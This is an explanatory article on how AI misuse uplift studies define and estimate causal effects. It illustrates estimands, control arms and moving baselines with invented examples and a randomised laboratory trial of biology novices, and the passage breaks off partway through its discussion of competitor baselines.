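# What AI uplift studies estimate: defining uplift as a causal effect in research on misuse

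## What "uplift" means and why it needs a definition

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people carry out a task with and without an AI system. In research on misuse, the task stands in for part of a dangerous undertaking, such as the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon, and researchers want to know whether the system would help someone cause serious harm. Uplift is the change in what people can do that an AI system causes, relative to a stated comparison condition. This definition allows the change to be a difference or a ratio, and to concern the average participant or the best one, so a single set of results can yield several figures for uplift.

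In the usual design, researchers give one group access to AI tools (the AI arm) and another group basic internet access without AI assistance (the control arm), according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. The endpoint is the outcome they measure for each participant, such as task completion or a graded score.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, one in government and one at an AI company. They discussed 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which chance decides who receives the treatment. Seven of the 16 studies at least partly concerned worst-case misuse. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the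 largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The single company interviewee is weak evidence of how much of this work companies do, because Paskov and colleagues approached industry several times and attributed the low response to limits on disclosure. Three of the studies were unlikely to be published because of proprietary or security concerns.

The decision at stake is usually whether to release a new model and with which safeguards. Large developers have published voluntary frameworks that tie this decision to risk thresholds, some of them worded in terms of uplift. The EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 provide for public reporting of safety evaluations. Most existing evaluations, however, compare AI systems with each other. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, described the gap this leaves in biology.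 In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do alone.

### Two outcomes per person, one of them observed

"The same novice" is the difficult part of that question. Statisticians write it down with potential outcomes: the result a person would have with AI, *Y*(1), and the result the same person would have without it, *Y*(0). *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three statistical frameworks, traces the idea to Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923 and to Rubin, who extended it in 1974 to data from outside experiments. The effect of AI on one person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). If *T* is 1 for someone in the AI arm and 0 for someone in the control arm, the score that researchers record is

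*T* × *Y*(1) + (1 − *T*) × *Y*(0)

and one of the two terms always vanishes. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, which Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference. In effect, half the data are always missing.

Testing each person twice, once with AI and once without, does not supply both scores as they would be from a fresh start. Someone who has worked through a task with an AI system has already practiced it, and that practice changes the second score.

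Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not can give a misleading estimate of uplift, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, gives a medical example. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients, and surgery through a small puncture succeeded in 83%. But open surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was lower because doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. With AI tools, the bias is likely to run the other way and exaggerate what the tools do. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people.

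### Ten people and five answers

If we could observe both potential outcomes for each person, the data might look like the table below, which gives invented scores out of 100 for ten people on a planning task. A score of 70 or more counts as success.

| Participant | Score without AI | Score with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 25 | 40 | 15 |
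| E | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| F | 35 | 45 | 10 |
| G | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| H | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| I | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| J | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **36.5** | **50.2** | **13.7** |

Even with everything known, there are at least five ways to state the effect.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 50.2 − 36.5 | 13.7 points |
| Ratio of mean scores | 50.2 ÷ 36.5 | 1.38 |
| Difference in success rates | 20% − 10% | 10 percentage points |
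| Ratio of success rates | 20% ÷ 10% | 2 |
| Gain of the best participant | 82 − 80 | 2 points |

Each of these figures is arithmetically correct, and a study could report any of them as "the uplift". One press release could announce that AI doubled the success rate, and another that it gave the most capable participant almost no benefit, both based on the same ten people. The figures differ because they use different parts of the table. Nine people gained at least 10 points, but only participant I crossed the pass mark, so the success rates don't reflect A's rise from 10 to 30. The doubling and the 10-percentage-point difference compare the same two success rates, one by division and the other by subtraction, but can give very different impressions when success is rare.

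The choice of pass mark also affects the estimate. If the pass mark had been 40 points, the success rate would have been 40% without AI and 80% with it. With a pass mark of 80, it would have been 10% in both cases, even though everyone in the table scored higher with AI.

Clinical trials met this problem long before AI research did, and drug regulators have a vocabulary for it. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, keeps three things apart:

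- The **estimand** is the exact quantity that a study sets out to learn.
- The **estimator** is the calculation that researchers apply to the data.
- The **estimate** is the number that comes out.

Every row of the second table is a different estimand. A full description of an estimand has five parts, from the population to the summary measure, and the guideline calls for researchers to define it before the trial begins. Kelly and colleagues explain that if the estimand isn't fixed in advance, researchers can switch to a different quantity after seeing the data, which raises the risk of a false positive. In the invented example, someone could choose the doubling to get an alarming result or J's 2 points to get a reassuring one, without falsifying anything.

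### What randomisation recovers

A real study records only one score per person. Suppose chance puts A, C, E, G and I in the AI arm and the other five in the control arm. The AI arm averages 48.0 and the control arm 41.0. The estimand is the mean gain, whose true value is 13.7 points. The estimator is the difference between the two averages, which gives an estimate of 7.0 points, about half the true value.

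If the arms are swapped, B, D, F, H and J average 52.4 with the AI system, the others average 32.0 without it, and the estimate is 20.4. The average of this estimate and the earlier 7.0 is exactly 13.7, the true average effect. Ten people can be divided into two arms of five in 252 ways, and each division has a mirror image. The estimates from each mirrored pair average 13.7 because the two divisions together use every score in the table once. The difference in averages is therefore correct on average over all possible draws, and statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. Neyman proved the general result in 1923. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) describes his framework as treating the potential outcomes as fixed numbers and only the assignment as random, as in this table.

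According to *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022), randomisation balances both the traits researchers have measured and those they have not. This balance holds only on average over many draws, so a single draw of ten people can give a very misleading estimate. If the five weakest participants landed in the AI arm, the estimate would be −15 points, and AI would look harmful even though it helped everyone in the group. If the five strongest landed there, the estimate would be 42.4 points. The 252 possible estimates have a standard deviation of about 12 points, nearly as large as the effect itself, but larger arms would reduce that spread.

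Four of the five quantities can be estimated in this way because each needs only an average or a success rate from each arm. The fifth, the gain of the best participant, cannot be estimated because J is in only one arm and J's score in the other is never observed. For the same reason, we cannot tell from a trial how many participants gained from AI. An average gain of 13.7 points could mean that everyone gained a little, or that some people gained a lot while others lost.

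The two columns of scores also make sense only if "with AI" means the same thing for everyone and nobody's score depends on someone else's assignment. Both conditions can fail in uplift studies. A developer may update the model halfway through a study, so late participants receive a different treatment from early ones. A participant in the AI arm may pass answers to a friend in the control arm, which raises the control scores and makes the effect look smaller. Paskov and colleagues point out that such violations also occur in mature fields, but find the problem greater in uplift studies because AI systems change so quickly and are so widely used in everyday work.

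### Conflicting definitions

With so many quantities available, a shared definition would help, and Kelly and colleagues found none. They compared how four organisations use the word:

| Organisation | Use of "uplift" |
|---|---|
| RAND, a US research institute | Any increase in human performance from access to AI |
| UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute | How bad actors might use AI systems to carry out harmful tasks in the real world |
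| Anthropic | A similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with no methodological definition |
| OpenAI | Rare; where it occurs, a change in performance from one model version to another |

The comparison uses one document per organisation, all from 2024 or 2025, so it is better evidence of confusion in those years than of any organisation's settled policy. Still, the definitions differ in substance. RAND's would count helping an accountant work faster as uplift, while the British one covers only misuse. The usage Kelly and colleagues found at OpenAI involves no human participants, so a model could show "uplift" over its predecessor without anyone having tested whether people do better with it. The term has another meaning in machine learning, where "uplift modelling" is a technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to a treatment. Analysts apply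 it after an experiment, often to decide whom to target.

In most of these usages, "uplift" implies improvement, but the effect of AI on a person's performance can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues prefer "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI system gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, causing substantial confusion. A study designed only to detect improvement could miss any resulting loss in performance. The word "uplift" is now too common to abandon, so its definition must allow negative values, such as an uplift of −5 points.

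The same paper objects to treating uplift as a yes-or-no matter. It calls for several measurements at key points along a laboratory protocol, together with close observation of how participants use the AI system. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, ask for a single primary outcome, or a composite with weights justified beforehand. Researchers can meet both demands by taking many measurements and saying in advance which one will support the main claim.

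### A claim stated in full

Kelly and colleagues also offer a one-sentence template for reporting a result. It has a slot for the population and task, the form of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval (a range of effects compatible with the data), the human outcome, the comparison condition, the study period, and the scope beyond which the claim would need more evidence. For the first random draw above, with a few details of the setting made up, the completed sentence would run:

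> Ten volunteers took part in a one-day comparison on a planning task scored out of 100. The estimated effect of assignment to the AI system, compared with internet access alone, was a 7-point increase in mean score (95% confidence interval −25 to 39). Claims about other people, tasks or AI systems need further evidence.

Written out like this, the result is clearly too imprecise to act on. Reporting only that "AI raised scores by 17%" (48.0 against 41.0) would have hidden that. The word "assignment" also matters, because being given an AI system is not the same as using it.

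The template requires researchers to disclose their choices but does not determine them. Researchers can report the estimated change as a ratio of success rates or as a difference in means, and the template does not settle which of these a decision about release should rest on. Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that their wider framework has yet to go through systematic community review or a pilot. The template is already useful for testing other people's claims. For example, "The model doubles the success rate" fills one slot and part of another, but leaves out who the participants were, what they had in place of the model, and how many of them succeeded without it.

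## The five parts of an estimand, shown on a laboratory trial

The drug regulators' guideline, ICH E9(R1), divides an estimand into five parts: the treatment conditions, the population, the endpoint, the handling of intercurrent events, and the summary measure. An intercurrent event happens after assignment and either changes what a person's outcome means or prevents the outcome from existing. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug or die before the final measurement.

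A large laboratory trial of AI assistance followed this guideline. Slightly fewer people completed the whole sequence of tasks with AI than without it, but on one task the people with AI did better and finished sooner. Both results are correct because they measure different outcomes.

### Why drug regulators introduced the guideline

Since 1998, regulators had relied on the intention-to-treat principle, under which analysts compare patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they kept to the treatment. This preserves the balance that randomisation creates. The FDA edition of ICH E9(R1) does not dispute that benefit, but it questions whether the resulting effect is always the one that matters most for a decision.

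The label "intention to treat" could also hide what analysts had done. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab that measured lung function after 12 weeks. Some patients stopped the drug early or needed rescue medication. The analysts called their method intention-to-treat, but treated every measurement taken after such an event as missing and used a statistical model that in effect filled the gaps. They therefore estimated how patients would have done if everyone had stayed on dupilumab and nobody had needed rescue medication. A reader who trusted the label would have thought the estimate was the effect of prescribing the drug, with early stopping and rescue medication included.

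Clark, Kahan and colleagues (2022) report in *Estimands* that incomplete descriptions like this are common in clinical research. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and pharmaceutical companies agree on common rules, adopted the guideline on estimands in November 2019. Kahan and colleagues report that medicines regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, China and several other places now require companies to state their estimands.

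### The trial and its primary estimand

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The participants worked alone, using low-risk materials, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Participants received safety training, a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory, but no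 protocols. They had to work out which equipment and materials they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

| Part of the estimand | What it settles | In this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment conditions | What the two groups receive | Internet plus AI models, against internet alone |
| Population | Whom the effect concerns | Adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques |
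| Endpoint | What researchers record for each person | Whether the person completed all three core tasks |
| Intercurrent events | What happens to the data when someone leaves or breaks the rules | Everyone counts in the arm to which chance assigned them |
| Summary measure | How individual outcomes become one comparison | Success rate in the AI arm minus success rate in the control arm |

The primary estimand is the difference between the share of laboratory novices who would complete the core sequence within eight weeks with the internet and AI models, and the share who would do so with the internet alone. Both shares count all novices, whether or not they stayed to the end. Each part of this definition involves further unstated decisions.

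Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The treatment was access to whatever these three companies offered at the time, so it included such updates. Nobody can therefore attribute the result to a particular model, and access to later models would be a different treatment. Everyone in both arms had four hours of training in AI use before assignment, so the trial estimates the effect of access for people with some training, and untrained novices might gain less.

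The population in the estimand is also broader than the group that took part. Participants came from the Boston area and could spare four hours a day, five days a week, for hourly pay. About 81% were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. Randomisation alone doesn't justify applying the result to novices in general or to people who intend harm. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

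The endpoint needed a pass mark for each task. After the laboratory work had ended, the team lowered the mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value, because participants had received only small volumes of DNA. The new mark matched what the staff could achieve. Moving a pass mark changes the estimand, and the FDA edition warns that changing it during a trial can damage the trial's credibility. Here, the team made the change before learning who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one arm.

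### When participants leave

The handling of intercurrent events is the least familiar of the five parts. Suppose a participant passes cell culture and then leaves the trial in week five. The guideline offers five strategies:

| Strategy | What researchers do with this participant |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Count what the person achieved in the eight weeks, regardless of the departure |
| Composite | Treat the departure itself as a failure, even on cell culture |
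| While on treatment | Use only the results up to week five |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what the person would have achieved by staying |
| Principal stratum | Ask only about people who would stay in either arm |

With complete data from a randomised trial, researchers can estimate treatment policy, composite and while-on-treatment effects with few assumptions. Hypothetical and principal stratum effects depend on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the trial's data, as Kahan and colleagues explain.

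Hong and colleagues chose the treatment policy strategy for their primary estimand. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions. Two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the AI tools, and four in the control arm admitted to using AI at least once. The analysis kept all of them in their original arms. It therefore estimates the effect of having access to the AI models, averaged over people who hardly used them and people who used them heavily, rather than the effect of using them.

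The team's list of intercurrent events includes withdrawal from the study, whereas the guideline treats withdrawal as a cause of missing data. The distinction matters in a drug trial because a patient who withdraws still has a blood pressure that researchers could have measured. A participant who leaves this laboratory trial can't complete any more tasks, so there is no later outcome to measure.

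The choice between the treatment policy and composite strategies would have made little difference either. Of the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions, four had passed cell culture, two in each arm. Counting those four as failures would leave the difference between the arms on that task at 13.6 percentage points.

### Six answers from the same participants

The table below lists the trial's results for the primary estimand and for five others, each of which differs from the primary one in at least one part. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

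| Question | AI arm | Control arm | Effect of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person complete the core sequence? | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Pre-specified, primary |
| Did the person complete cell culture? | 68.8% | 55.3% | Ratio 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Pre-specified, secondary |
| Did the person complete cell culture, among those who attended fully? | 79.7% | 62.5% | Ratio 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | Pre-specified, supporting |
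| How long did cell culture take, up to day 53? | 33.3 days | 39.3 days | 6.0 days less (1.0 to 11.1) | Pre-specified, exploratory |
| At how many steps was the AI arm ahead? | – | – | 21 of 22 | Exploratory, outside the pre-specified estimands |
| How much does AI raise success on a "typical" task? | – | – | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Post hoc |

"Pre-specified" refers to two documents here. The team registered the trial before participants began, and registered a detailed analysis plan while the trial was under way but before anyone doing the analysis knew who was in which arm. Between the two registrations, they replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which suits very small numbers of successes, and this changed the estimator but not the estimand.

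Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage of AI. If nobody in the AI arm had completed the sequence, the *P* value would have been 1 and the result would still have been reported as no significant benefit. The confidence interval is more informative because it extends in both directions.

#### One task instead of three

The primary comparison depends on nine successes among 153 people, so two more successes in the AI arm would have reversed its direction. Cell culture had 95 successes, so its results are much more informative, though about a narrower question. The AI arm's advantage in cell culture just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.059).

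*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives success rates for the remaining tasks. The AI arm had higher rates than the arm without AI for virus production (18% against 12%), measuring RNA (10% against 7%) and the warm-up (82% against 78%), but a slightly lower rate for molecular cloning (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

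Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four secondary outcomes, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill. If AI has no effect on any of them, four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. This mattered little in the full group, where none of the four results was statistically significant, but it is a reason for caution about any single task that does show a significant result.

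Participants could attempt virus production only after they had succeeded at cell culture. A higher success rate in the AI arm could therefore come from help with producing the virus or from earlier help with cell culture. Comparing all participants in the two arms still gives a fair estimate of how AI access changes the chance of completing virus production within eight weeks, but it does not isolate AI's help with that step.

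#### Only the people who stayed

When the team restricted the cell culture comparison to people who had attended at least 35 sessions, the gap grew from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points and became statistically significant (*P* = 0.025). This restriction changed the population but not the endpoint or the summary.

Participants become full attenders only after assignment, so limiting the analysis to them can break the balance between the arms. If AI assistance led weak participants to stay when they would otherwise have quit, the AI arm's full attenders would include more of them, and the comparison would understate the benefit. If frustration with the AI tools drove weak participants away, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Each arm had 64 full attenders, but the kinds of people who stayed could still differ between the arms.

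Hong and colleagues describe the analysis as an estimate of the effect under ideal adherence, but the FDA edition warns that such analyses can be severely biased and may not correspond to any relevant estimand. They do not estimate the effect among people who would have stayed whichever arm they were assigned to, because nobody knows which of the full attenders would have left if assigned to the other arm. The 17.2-point estimate supports the result for the full group but should not replace it.

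#### Six days or fourteen

The time saved on cell culture reflects how many people succeeded as well as how fast they worked. The analysts computed the average time to success up to a cut-off at about day 53, and counted the full 53 days for anyone who had not succeeded by then. More successes therefore lower the average even if nobody works faster. If every success in both arms had come on day 30, the higher success rate in the AI arm would by itself have produced a gap of about three days.

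Comparing medians instead of restricted averages gives a much larger time saving from the same data. Half of the AI arm had passed cell culture by about day 31 and half of the control arm by about day 45, a difference of about 14 days. The restricted averages differ by six days. Neither figure describes how much time a particular person would save.

The analysis of time to success also handled departures differently. For the primary endpoint, someone who left without finishing counted as not having finished. For time to success, the team used a hypothetical strategy in which they stopped following people once they left and in effect assumed that their later chances of success would have matched those of the people still working. That assumption may overstate the chances of people who were doing badly when they left.

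Calendar days are a rough measure of effort because participants worked on several tasks at once. For cell culture, the number of attempts differed in the same direction, with a median of three in the AI arm and four in the control arm. For the whole core sequence, the average time was nearly the same in both arms, mainly because so few people finished.

#### Progress along the way

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many participants reached each one. The count was higher in the AI arm for every step except the last one in molecular cloning. Active Site reports a higher count for 16 of 17 steps, and 17 fits the number of steps in the three core tasks alone.

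The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. People must pass the fourth step of a task to reach the fifth, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. In the team's statistical model, which analysed each task separately, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, which is moderate evidence of a benefit.

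The result also depends on where the steps are set. Before the trial, the team registered one intermediate milestone for each task. For virus production, 10 of 77 people in the AI arm and 10 of 76 in the control arm reached the milestone, which put the AI arm behind by a fraction of a percentage point. The later breakdown into steps used a lower threshold at that point, and there the AI arm was ahead. With the registered threshold instead, the AI arm would have been ahead on 20 of the 22 steps.

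Other records from the trial show why early progress need not lead to success. In molecular cloning, people in the AI arm submitted their first request for materials sooner than those in the control arm, but both arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models often generated wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The trial would have shown a clear benefit if the endpoint had been submitting any request, but almost none if the request had to be correct.

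Asking the participants would have given yet another answer. Between weeks two and eight, people in the AI arm came to see the AI as less helpful, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Participants in both arms most often named YouTube as the most useful resource.

#### A "typical" task

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks. They compared four statistical models and selected the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. The selected model uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in participants' skill. They used it to predict how much AI would help new participants on a similar new task. The predicted ratio was 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1.

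This estimand differs from the primary one in almost every part. The people are hypothetical, the endpoint is success on a task that nobody in the trial attempted, and the summary is a ratio. It also relies on the five tasks being a reasonable guide to other tasks in the field. By coincidence, its interval has the same upper limit, 2.62, as the interval for the core sequence.

That limit applies to a single task, but ratios can compound over several. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three tasks, and success on each were independent of the others, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The trial's tasks were less regular than this example, but the ratio for a whole project can still exceed the limit for the average task.

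The same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence, while the direct comparison gave 0.79. Both figures estimate the same effect, but they differ because the estimators do. The direct comparison uses only the nine people who finished, while the model also uses everyone's results on the separate tasks. The model is probably the better guide to the direction of the effect, provided that AI helps in roughly similar ways across tasks. It is weaker as a test of a claim made in advance, because the team chose it after the low completion rates were known, and its interval still includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

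Readers of Active Site's summary could easily miss this change of method. The summary gives the raw completion rates of 5% and 7%, and a best estimate that uplift for the average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. Those limits match the model's interval for the core sequence. The interval for the raw rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Under the FDA edition, trial reports should specify whether each analysis was planned in advance, added while the trial was still blinded, or performed afterwards. Hong and colleagues label the pooled analysis as post hoc in their paper, but the summary omits the label.

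### A difference in the plan, ratios in the paper

The primary estimand was a difference between two success rates, but the paper's main text reports the effects on success mostly as ratios, with the differences in a supplementary table. For the core sequence, the difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

The choice between a difference and a ratio affects what the trial can be said to have ruled out. When Hong and colleagues decided how many people to recruit, they assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence, a difference of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.15. The interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points, so the data are incompatible with the planned difference, but the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so the planned ratio remains possible. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted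 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. The data also exclude that 15-point difference but not the corresponding ratio of 2.25.

The two verdicts differ because only 6.6% of the control arm completed the sequence, about a third of what the team had expected. Doubling that rate would add only 6.6 percentage points, which is just inside the interval for the difference. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, but they don't specify how large an increase would be substantial. The conclusion holds if "substantially" means by 20 percentage points, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

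## What AI assistance is compared with

The laboratory trial compared AI models plus the internet with the internet alone. If the control arm had received something else, such as an older AI model or an expert's help, the uplift would have been different, even if the results in the AI arm had stayed the same. The outcome without AI, *Y*(0), is undefined until researchers decide what people have instead of the AI system.

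Suppose 18% of novices succeed at a task when they have a new AI model and the internet. The table gives invented success rates for five possible control arms.

| What the control arm has | Success rate | Uplift of the new model | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet as it was in a past year | 5% | 13 points | How much easier is the task than it was before modern AI? |
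| Today's internet with AI features blocked | 6% | 12 points | What does the model add to everything else online? |
| Today's internet with AI answers built in | 10% | 8 points | What does the model add to what an ordinary user already gets? |
| Last year's AI models, still available | 15% | 3 points | What does one more release add? |
| Help from a human expert | 40% | −22 points | Can the model take the place of an expert? |

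The same model therefore has an uplift of anything from 13 points to −22.

### Choosing the control arm

Blocking AI features isolates what the model adds to other resources, so it suits a decision about whether the model needs safeguards at all. Hong and colleagues used this design, giving their control arm Google, Wikipedia and YouTube but blocking AI models on the laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and participants could read discussion forums but not post in them. A novice at home can ask strangers for help, so this control arm had less than the internet normally offers. If AI partly makes up for missing human help, the trial's estimates are larger than they would have been if participants could have posted questions on forums.

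Participants in the AI arm could also search the internet, but did so less than those in the control arm. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving people the option to use AI alongside search, rather than the effect of replacing search with AI.

Blocking AI in the control arm becomes more artificial as people get used to AI. Someone who normally asks a chatbot may search badly without one, and a control arm of such people would make the uplift look larger. The alternative is to let the control arm use the internet as it is now, including the AI-written answers above search results. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a product would change what the public can already do. However, "internet access" then means something different each year, so two studies with identical wording can have different control arms. The same difficulty arose before chatbots. One researcher whom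 Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so studies of Copilot measure its effect relative to those earlier tools.

Comparing AI assistance with the tools available in a past year suits decisions that depend on the overall change since then, such as whether governments need to respond. But researchers cannot give participants the internet of, say, 2021. They can block AI on today's internet and accept that newer tutorials and videos remain, or they can reuse the control arm of an old study and lose the benefit of randomisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses no participants. It draws on historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate what the risk would be without language models, and then estimates how much the models add. This works better for cyberattacks,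 which have a historical record, than for a loss of control over AI, which has no equivalent without AI.

For a decision about releasing another model, the natural comparison is with models that people can already use. These may be open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or closed models, which run on the provider's servers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, but nobody can effectively withdraw an open-weight one. An estimate of uplift over a closed model is therefore out of date once the provider takes that model offline.

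According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight release adds little risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, though most evaluations don't measure this systematically. Safeguards also complicate the comparison, because a closed model may refuse a request that an equally capable open-weight model would answer once someone has removed its safeguards by further training. A realistic trial would give the control arm the closed model with its safeguards on, and the AI arm the open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

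Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed gave the control arm access to human experts. This comparison suits a threat model in which a shortage of willing experts holds attackers back. A negative result would not be reassuring on its own, because far more people can get a model than an expert, and the model may still help them. In the table, the model is 22 points worse than an expert but 12 points better than the internet without AI.

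### A fixed year or the present day

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the baseline should stay fixed at a past year or change as technology does. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, so it has the same ambiguity as uplift. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also raised the question of whether a baseline that includes current AI covers a company's own systems or only its competitors'.

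The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives arguments for and against comparing AI assistance with the tools available in a fixed year. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some members name a year in their safety frameworks, while others refer to currently available tools. A fixed year prevents what the Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". If the baseline improves along with public resources, each new model can look no more helpful than the last while the absolute level of capability rises. But a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long term, because the risk from other sources changes too.

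In the invented example, the new model's uplift is 13 points over the old internet and 3 points over last year's models, which had already added the other 10. Suppose a developer's rule requires extra safeguards at an uplift of 10 points. The new model would need them under the fixed baseline of the old internet, but not under the current baseline of last year's models.

The best argument for the current baseline is that it measures the effect of withholding the new model. If last year's models stay available, withholding the new one would lower the success rate from 18% to 15%, not to the 5% seen with the old internet. A fixed baseline can also make a harmless product look dangerous. If better videos and cheaper equipment raised the success rate without AI to 25%, a chatbot that added nothing would still show an uplift of 20 points over the old internet.

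There is also a commercial argument. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* warns that static standards could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. That concerns which developers bear the burden of caution, and it does not make the 13-point figure less accurate.

Small increments over the current baseline are very hard to detect, a practical problem that these documents do not discuss. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 90 in each arm for a rise from 5% to 18%. A study with 110 participants in total, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, would nearly always find no significant uplift over last year's models, whether or not the new model added 3 points.

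### Small steps and a large total

The concern about moving baselines is clearest over several releases. Suppose each new model adds 3 points, and a developer accepts any release that adds less than 5 points to what is already available.

| Release | Success rate | Uplift over the previous release | Uplift over the old internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's models | 15% | – | 10 points |
| New model | 18% | 3 points | 13 points |
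| Second new model | 21% | 3 points | 16 points |
| Third new model | 24% | 3 points | 19 points |
| Fourth new model | 27% | 3 points | 22 points |
| Fifth new model | 30% | 3 points | 25 points |

All five new models pass, although together they double the success rate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small additions could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone intending it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in risk. Whether it could depends on how the rule sets its limit. A limit in percentage points allows the success rate to rise by at most a fixed amount with each release. If the rule instead allowed each model to raise the rate by a fifth, as in the step from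 15% to 18%, the rate could double about every four releases.

A moving baseline does not have to let risk accumulate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline moves under this principle, but no increase is allowed, so risk cannot build up in small steps. Risk accumulates in the table because each release gets a new allowance above a moving baseline.

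Comparing each model with its competitors can also give every model an uplift of zero. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, because of the other four mines. Some courts hold every company liable in such cases, even though no single company's precautions would have prevented the harm. Similarly, if three equally capable models each raise success from 5% to 15%, removing any one changes nothing, so each has an uplift of zero over the other two, although the three together have an uplift of 10 points.

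*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies a related problem with counting models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others will behave recklessly.

Even the claim that a similar model is already available needs care. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing the total risk of misuse:

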